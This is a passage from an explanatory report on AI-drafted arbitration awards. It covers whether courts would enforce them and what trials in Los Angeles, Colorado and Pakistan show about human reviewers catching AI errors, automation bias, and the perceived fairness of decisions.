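None of these standards sets a minimum amount of checking, and neither do the association's rules for AI-led cases. A reviewer could meet the EU's requirement and still approve every draft, so the requirement's value depends on whether reviewers catch errors in practice.

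### Whether a court would enforce an award made by a model alone

The loser of an arbitration often pays voluntarily. If not, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award. Most countries apply the New York Convention to awards made abroad. This 1958 treaty lists the reasons a court may refuse enforcement. Many countries have based their own arbitration laws on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template with a similar list.

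The best argument for enforcing a model's award is that the parties agreed to it. Under Article V(1)(d) of the Convention, a court may refuse enforcement if the tribunal or the procedure did not match the parties' agreement. The court considers the law of the country where the arbitration took place only if the parties had no agreement on the point. If the supplier and the buyer named a particular model as their only decision-maker, using a human arbitrator would depart from their contract. The Quebec ruling fits this argument because it protects the parties' choice of who decides. In the United States, the law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms.

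A model's verdict may not count as an arbitral award. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't clearly define arbitration. Legal scholars cited by Bloomberg Government say the US Supreme Court has described arbitration as a private process, based on a written contract and consent, before a neutral third party. A court could decide that only a person can be that third party. Schmitz considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. Some national laws are clearer, such as France's, which allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator in a domestic case.

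Under the Model Law, the procedure the parties agree on can't override the mandatory rules of the country where the arbitration takes place. If those rules require a human arbitrator, a court there could set aside an award made without one, and courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it. The Convention also lets any court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy, even if both parties agreed to the procedure. A judge who believes that only people should judge disputes might use that exception.

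The public policy objection looks weaker when an award only orders payment of an ordinary commercial sum. Sheehan stressed that public policy concerns an award's result rather than its reasoning, and an order to pay $34,000 has the same effect whether a person or a model made it. Courts in other countries may read the exception more broadly. The objection is more convincing when a company imposes an AI decision-maker on its customers through standard terms, because the argument for enforcement then relies on a choice the customers hardly made.

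Legislatures could settle whether the decision-maker must be human, though in the United States they may not agree. California's Senate passed a bill on 29 January 2026 that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a complete ban might conflict with federal law, because the Supreme Court has stopped states from interfering with the basic features of arbitration. It is still unsettled whether a human decision-maker is one of those features.

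A contract that names a model as the decision-maker may be safer in one respect than one that promises a human arbitrator who then approves whatever the model drafts. When the contract promises a human, the loser can argue, as Osman did, that the parties never got the arbitrator they had agreed on. The loser can't make that argument if the contract says a model will decide.

Parties who want a model to decide alone could also avoid calling the result an award. They could promise in the contract to accept the model's answer and put the disputed fees in escrow. If the buyer refused to release the money, the supplier would sue in an ordinary court for breach of that promise. The supplier would lose the benefit of the New York Convention, which matters little if both companies are in the same country. If all the buyer's assets are abroad, the loss matters a great deal, and paying a human arbitrator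 to read the file and decide is probably worth the cost.

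## What trials show about human review

Gorer describes an arbitrator's power to revise or reject an AI draft, but this power helps only if the arbitrator notices the mistakes. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analysed all the AI rules and guidelines of the New York courts and argues that the legal system substitutes process for evidence. Courts tell people to review AI output carefully but have little evidence that such review works.

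### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whoever produced it. Suppose the draft award in the uptime dispute puts the downtime at 346 minutes, while an arbitrator working alone would have found 200. An arbitrator with automation bias signs the draft. An anchored arbitrator checks the logs and removes some of the disputed minutes, but stops at 280, which is still over the limit of 216, and so finds for the wrong party.

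*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases that researchers have found in jurors and professional judges. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured anchoring on AI advice in medicine. It found that pathologists moved their estimates towards an AI system's prediction whether or not the prediction was accurate. The study cites a benchmark under which a rational person moves about halfway towards outside advice, and the pathologists moved further. Time pressure made the anchoring worse. More experienced pathologists relied on the system less, though this could also lead them to ignore good advice.

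Automation bias has also been reported in legal work. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that followed a model's rent calculation instead of undisputed documents. One anecdote can't show how common the bias is, so controlled trials are more useful.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

If a borrower doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment without a trial. Court staff first have to check the creditor's papers, for example to confirm that the claim isn't too old. In Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced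 the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

The researchers then built an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The model finds relevant quotations in the file, software confirms that they appear in the original, and the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement. In a randomised trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. With the assistant, average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and average time per requirement fell from about 49 seconds to 37.

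Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. But students without it tended to do slightly better on the same items, so the wrong recommendations probably misled a few people who would have decided correctly on their own. This harm was smaller than the benefit of the correct recommendations.

Human review also added little to the assistant's accuracy. Students working with the assistant scored one to three percentage points higher than it did alone on six requirements and two points lower on the seventh, but Worledge and colleagues did not find these differences statistically significant. Students without the assistant often rejected sound cases. Going by the published rates, in 204 reviews of whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, they found 29 of 32 defects but wrongly rejected about 42 cases. Students with the assistant found 31 defects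 and wrongly rejected about 23 cases.

This trial is the closest to contract disputes because its claims came from credit agreements. But the students were checking dates, addresses and balances, which is more like counting downtime than judging "reasonable efforts", and no opposing party had filed a brief. They also used the assistant for only one session. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows an algorithm more often when a larger share of cases comes with a recommendation. If real reviewers behave that way, a trial that supplies AI drafts in only some cases will understate automation bias at an institution that supplies them in every case.

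A trial with working officials was less encouraging. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. It drafted follow-up questions for the worker and the employer, which the official could edit. The questions were better than those in past cases, and officials rated the tool highly, but officials who worked without it in the same trial did just as well and just as fast. Perhaps knowing they were in a study made them take more care than usual. An institution that compares AI-assisted cases only with its old ones could credit the AI with an improvement it did not cause.

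### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment took place in working courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, all volunteers, to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
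|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general training | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General training only (control) | 182 | – | – |

The targeted training was six 90-minute lectures with exercises. It covered using the tool for research, summaries and drafting, and checking the tool's sources. The general course covered technology and law but did not teach the tool. Judges in the control group could still use other chatbots, and 55% of them described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. That share was about 13 percentage points higher among judges with the tool and targeted training.

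Mehmood and colleagues also classified what judges asked JudgeGPT to do. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted the model to write or edit the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from the judge. Some of these requests might breach the duty not to delegate. Targeted training led judges to use the model more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where models are more likely to invent an answer.

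The study's court outcomes come from annual records for 2021 to 2024, which give totals for each district rather than for each judge. Districts where more judges had received the tool and targeted training in March 2024 resolved more cases that year. At the median share of judges trained, one fifth, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

That seems too large to be the effect of the chatbot alone. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each resolved about 32% more cases. The average judge decides 115 cases a month, so each would have resolved around 440 extra cases a year, but these judges had sent a little over 200 prompts by week 40. The course may have helped in other ways. The share of trained judges in a district also wasn't completely random, because it depended on how many had volunteered, although the districts looked similar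 beforehand.

The court records also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, because judges in the other two groups didn't start their courses until February 2025, after the records end. *Courts of Tomorrow*, the experiment's registered design in the AEA RCT Registry, shows that the researchers originally planned to compare 488 judges who got the tool early in 2024 with 492 who would get it that November. The second group began training in September, so some of the comparison judges had the tool for the last few months of the year.

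The evidence on the quality of decisions is weaker still. With a fifth of judges trained, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, which is less than 1% of the average rate, and the fall was no longer statistically significant under the strictest corrections. Faster decisions did not lead to noticeably more appeals, which is reassuring. But whether a party appeals also depends on money and patience, and the losing party may never notice the judge's mistake. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but they may take years to appear.

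A GPT model also compared judgments that each judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The grading model came from the same company as the model behind JudgeGPT, and the later judgments contained more AI-written text, so a bias toward text like its own could explain part of the difference. The ratings also don't show that the later judgments were more often correct, because a clearer, better-argued judgment can still find for the wrong party.

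The experiment therefore supports the claim that trained judges will use such a tool, and gives some evidence that they resolve more cases with it. It doesn't show how often judges accept the tool's mistakes, because the researchers did not measure how many of its answers were wrong or what judges did with the wrong ones.

### How many wrong awards get past the reviewer

Suppose an AI evaluator drafts 100 awards and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but also wrongly changes 2 of the 90 sound drafts. That leaves 6 wrong awards, 4 that the reviewer missed and 2 that the reviewer introduced. A reviewer who corrects only 20% of the errors and makes the same 2 bad changes leaves 10 wrong awards, as many as with no review.

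| Review | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Wrong awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Catches 60% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Catches 20% | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

In general, if *E* drafts are wrong and *S* are sound, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the sound ones:

wrong awards = *E*(1 − *c*) + *S* × *f*

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong drafts (*c* × *E*) than they spoil sound ones (*f* × *S*). This becomes harder as the drafts improve. If only 2 drafts in 100 are wrong, a reviewer who still catches 60% of errors and spoils 2 in every 90 sound drafts will, on average, correct 1.2 drafts and spoil 2.2. About 3 awards would then be wrong, compared with 2 without review. The law students' many wrongful rejections suggest that an inexperienced reviewer may spoil sound drafts more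 often than this, though an arbitrator would probably change a draft less readily than a student would reject a form.

Caseload determines how long a reviewer has for each file. In a 40-hour week, a reviewer with 10 files can spend four hours on each, while one with 100 files has 24 minutes. Nobody has measured how arbitrators' catch rate falls when they have less time, but the Los Angeles figures give a rough idea. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none of the six with severe defects. The students without AI, who had more time and a checklist, rejected requests with severe defects in 8 of 11 reviews.

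An institution saves more money when each reviewer signs more awards. But if the heavier workload lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 20%, an institution with 1,000 awards a year will issue about 100 wrong awards instead of 60, and it will be paying reviewers who don't reduce the number of errors.

The number of changes reviewers make to AI drafts doesn't show whether those changes are right. In a trial described by Harvard Gazette (2024), a Wisconsin judge rejected 30% of an algorithm's bail recommendations, but may not have been right to do so. Reviewers can also depart from advice unfairly. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia found that judges who used AI risk scores appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

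An institution could measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing closed cases into their work and planting known errors in some of the drafts. This might also keep reviewers alert. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of law students about how much they check AI output. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The survey can't establish that these encounters led students to check more, since careful students may find more fabrications.

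### Five ways to organise the review

Arbitrators could avoid being anchored by the AI's draft by deciding the case before they see it, but this costs almost as much as ordinary arbitration. A cheaper option is to write down answers to just the two or three questions that decide the case, such as whether slow pages count as downtime, before opening the draft. Suppose the arbitrator and the AI each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time and make independent errors. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so nearly 99% of the answers they agree on will be correct. The arbitrator can then focus on the 18% where they differ.

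In a second design, used in the Los Angeles trial, the reviewer checks every citation and exhibit. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that let them check the evidence reduced the problem. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal documents saved 30% of the time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This result is a reason to direct arbitrators to marked passages in the logs rather than give them a summary.

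Checking citations would have exposed the invented authorities in the Quebec award, but it is less useful for finding omissions. In the Los Angeles trial, students found 13 of 19 defects in the evidence for the borrower's address when they worked without the assistant and 12 when they worked with it. A reviewer should therefore also open the exhibits that a draft doesn't cite, such as a maintenance notice that excuses part of the downtime.

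The cheapest of the five designs is probably to run two or more evaluators and send a person only the cases on which they disagree. Its weakness is that evaluators share errors. If a second evaluator makes the same mistake on 6 of the 10 wrong drafts, a person sees only the other 4, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would correct 2.4 of them on average. Adding more reviewers would not help with the 6 shared errors, because those drafts are never sent for review.

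Auditing a random sample of decisions can find these shared errors. Magesh and colleagues describe how federal and state teams already do this each quarter for unemployment benefits in the United States. Auditing is better at estimating the error rate than at protecting a particular party, and a small audit may miss the errors entirely. If 10 of 100 awards are wrong, a random sample of 10 will include none of the wrong ones about a third of the time.

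In a full rehearing on appeal, a new decision-maker hears the case again. Workers and employers in the benefits system can get one from an administrative law judge, but the loser of an arbitration usually can't unless the parties agreed to it beforehand. A rehearing can correct errors of any kind, including shared ones, but only when someone appeals, and many people won't. In Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond to the original claim, so a right to appeal would probably help few of the others. Companies with lawyers would appeal more often, though perhaps not when only $6,000 is at stake.

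### When the model checks the person

The model can also review a human decision. In *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), language models regraded law school exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. With a detailed marking guide, the correlation between the model's grades and the professor's reached 0.93. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes one use, in which the professor grades first and the model flags exams for a second look if its grade differs sharply.

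In arbitration, a person would decide each case as usual, and an AI evaluator would then read the same file. Suppose 10 of 100 human awards are wrong, and the evaluator disagrees with 7 of those and with 9 of the sound ones. Someone would then reread only those 16 files and could correct up to 7 errors. The other 3 would go unnoticed because the person and the model had made the same mistake. The rereading should happen before the arbitrator signs, and the reader should preferably be someone new who doesn't know which answer came from the model.

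This order keeps the first decision free of the model's influence, but it saves no drafting time. It also doesn't settle which is right when the two differ. Posner says there is no objective grade and probably a range of reasonable ones. His co-author Daniel Schwarcz, quoted in University of Minnesota Law School's *Dan Schwarcz* (2025), thinks the AI grades may have been more accurate than the human ones. A high correlation doesn't rule out large differences. If a model gave every exam ten points less than the professor, the correlation would be perfect, but many students near the pass mark would fail. Reviewers of awards should therefore directly compare the winner and the sum awarded.

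### Whether people accept the decision

People tend to see a decision by a machine as less fair than the same decision by a person. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*) call this the "human-AI fairness gap". In a smaller experiment, Demir, Rose and colleagues (*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, 2026) showed 264 people a legal decision and varied what they were told about its source. Participants rated the decision significantly less fair when told it came from an AI judge, but about as fair when told it came from a person and an AI together as when told it came from a person alone.

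*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, with 7,651 participants, on sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants read about either a human decision-maker, an algorithm, or a person who considered an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Human review closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants and partly among Black liberals, even when the person barely examined the recommendation.

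These participants were judging other people's cases. A supplier that has just lost $40,000 may care more about whether the arbitrator read its logs, and companies that regularly go to arbitration may know what questions to ask. Consent may also matter. Schwarcz told the ABA Journal that he won't let AI grade exams first because students expect a human grader and it would be unfair to change that without their agreement. Parties who opt in to an AI draft have agreed to it, but they may expect a more careful review than they will get.

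Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, where token human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. If a ten-minute review reassures people as well as a thorough one, an arbitration institution has little commercial reason to pay for the thorough one. If the institution published the share of planted errors its reviewers catch, parties could see the difference before they opt in.
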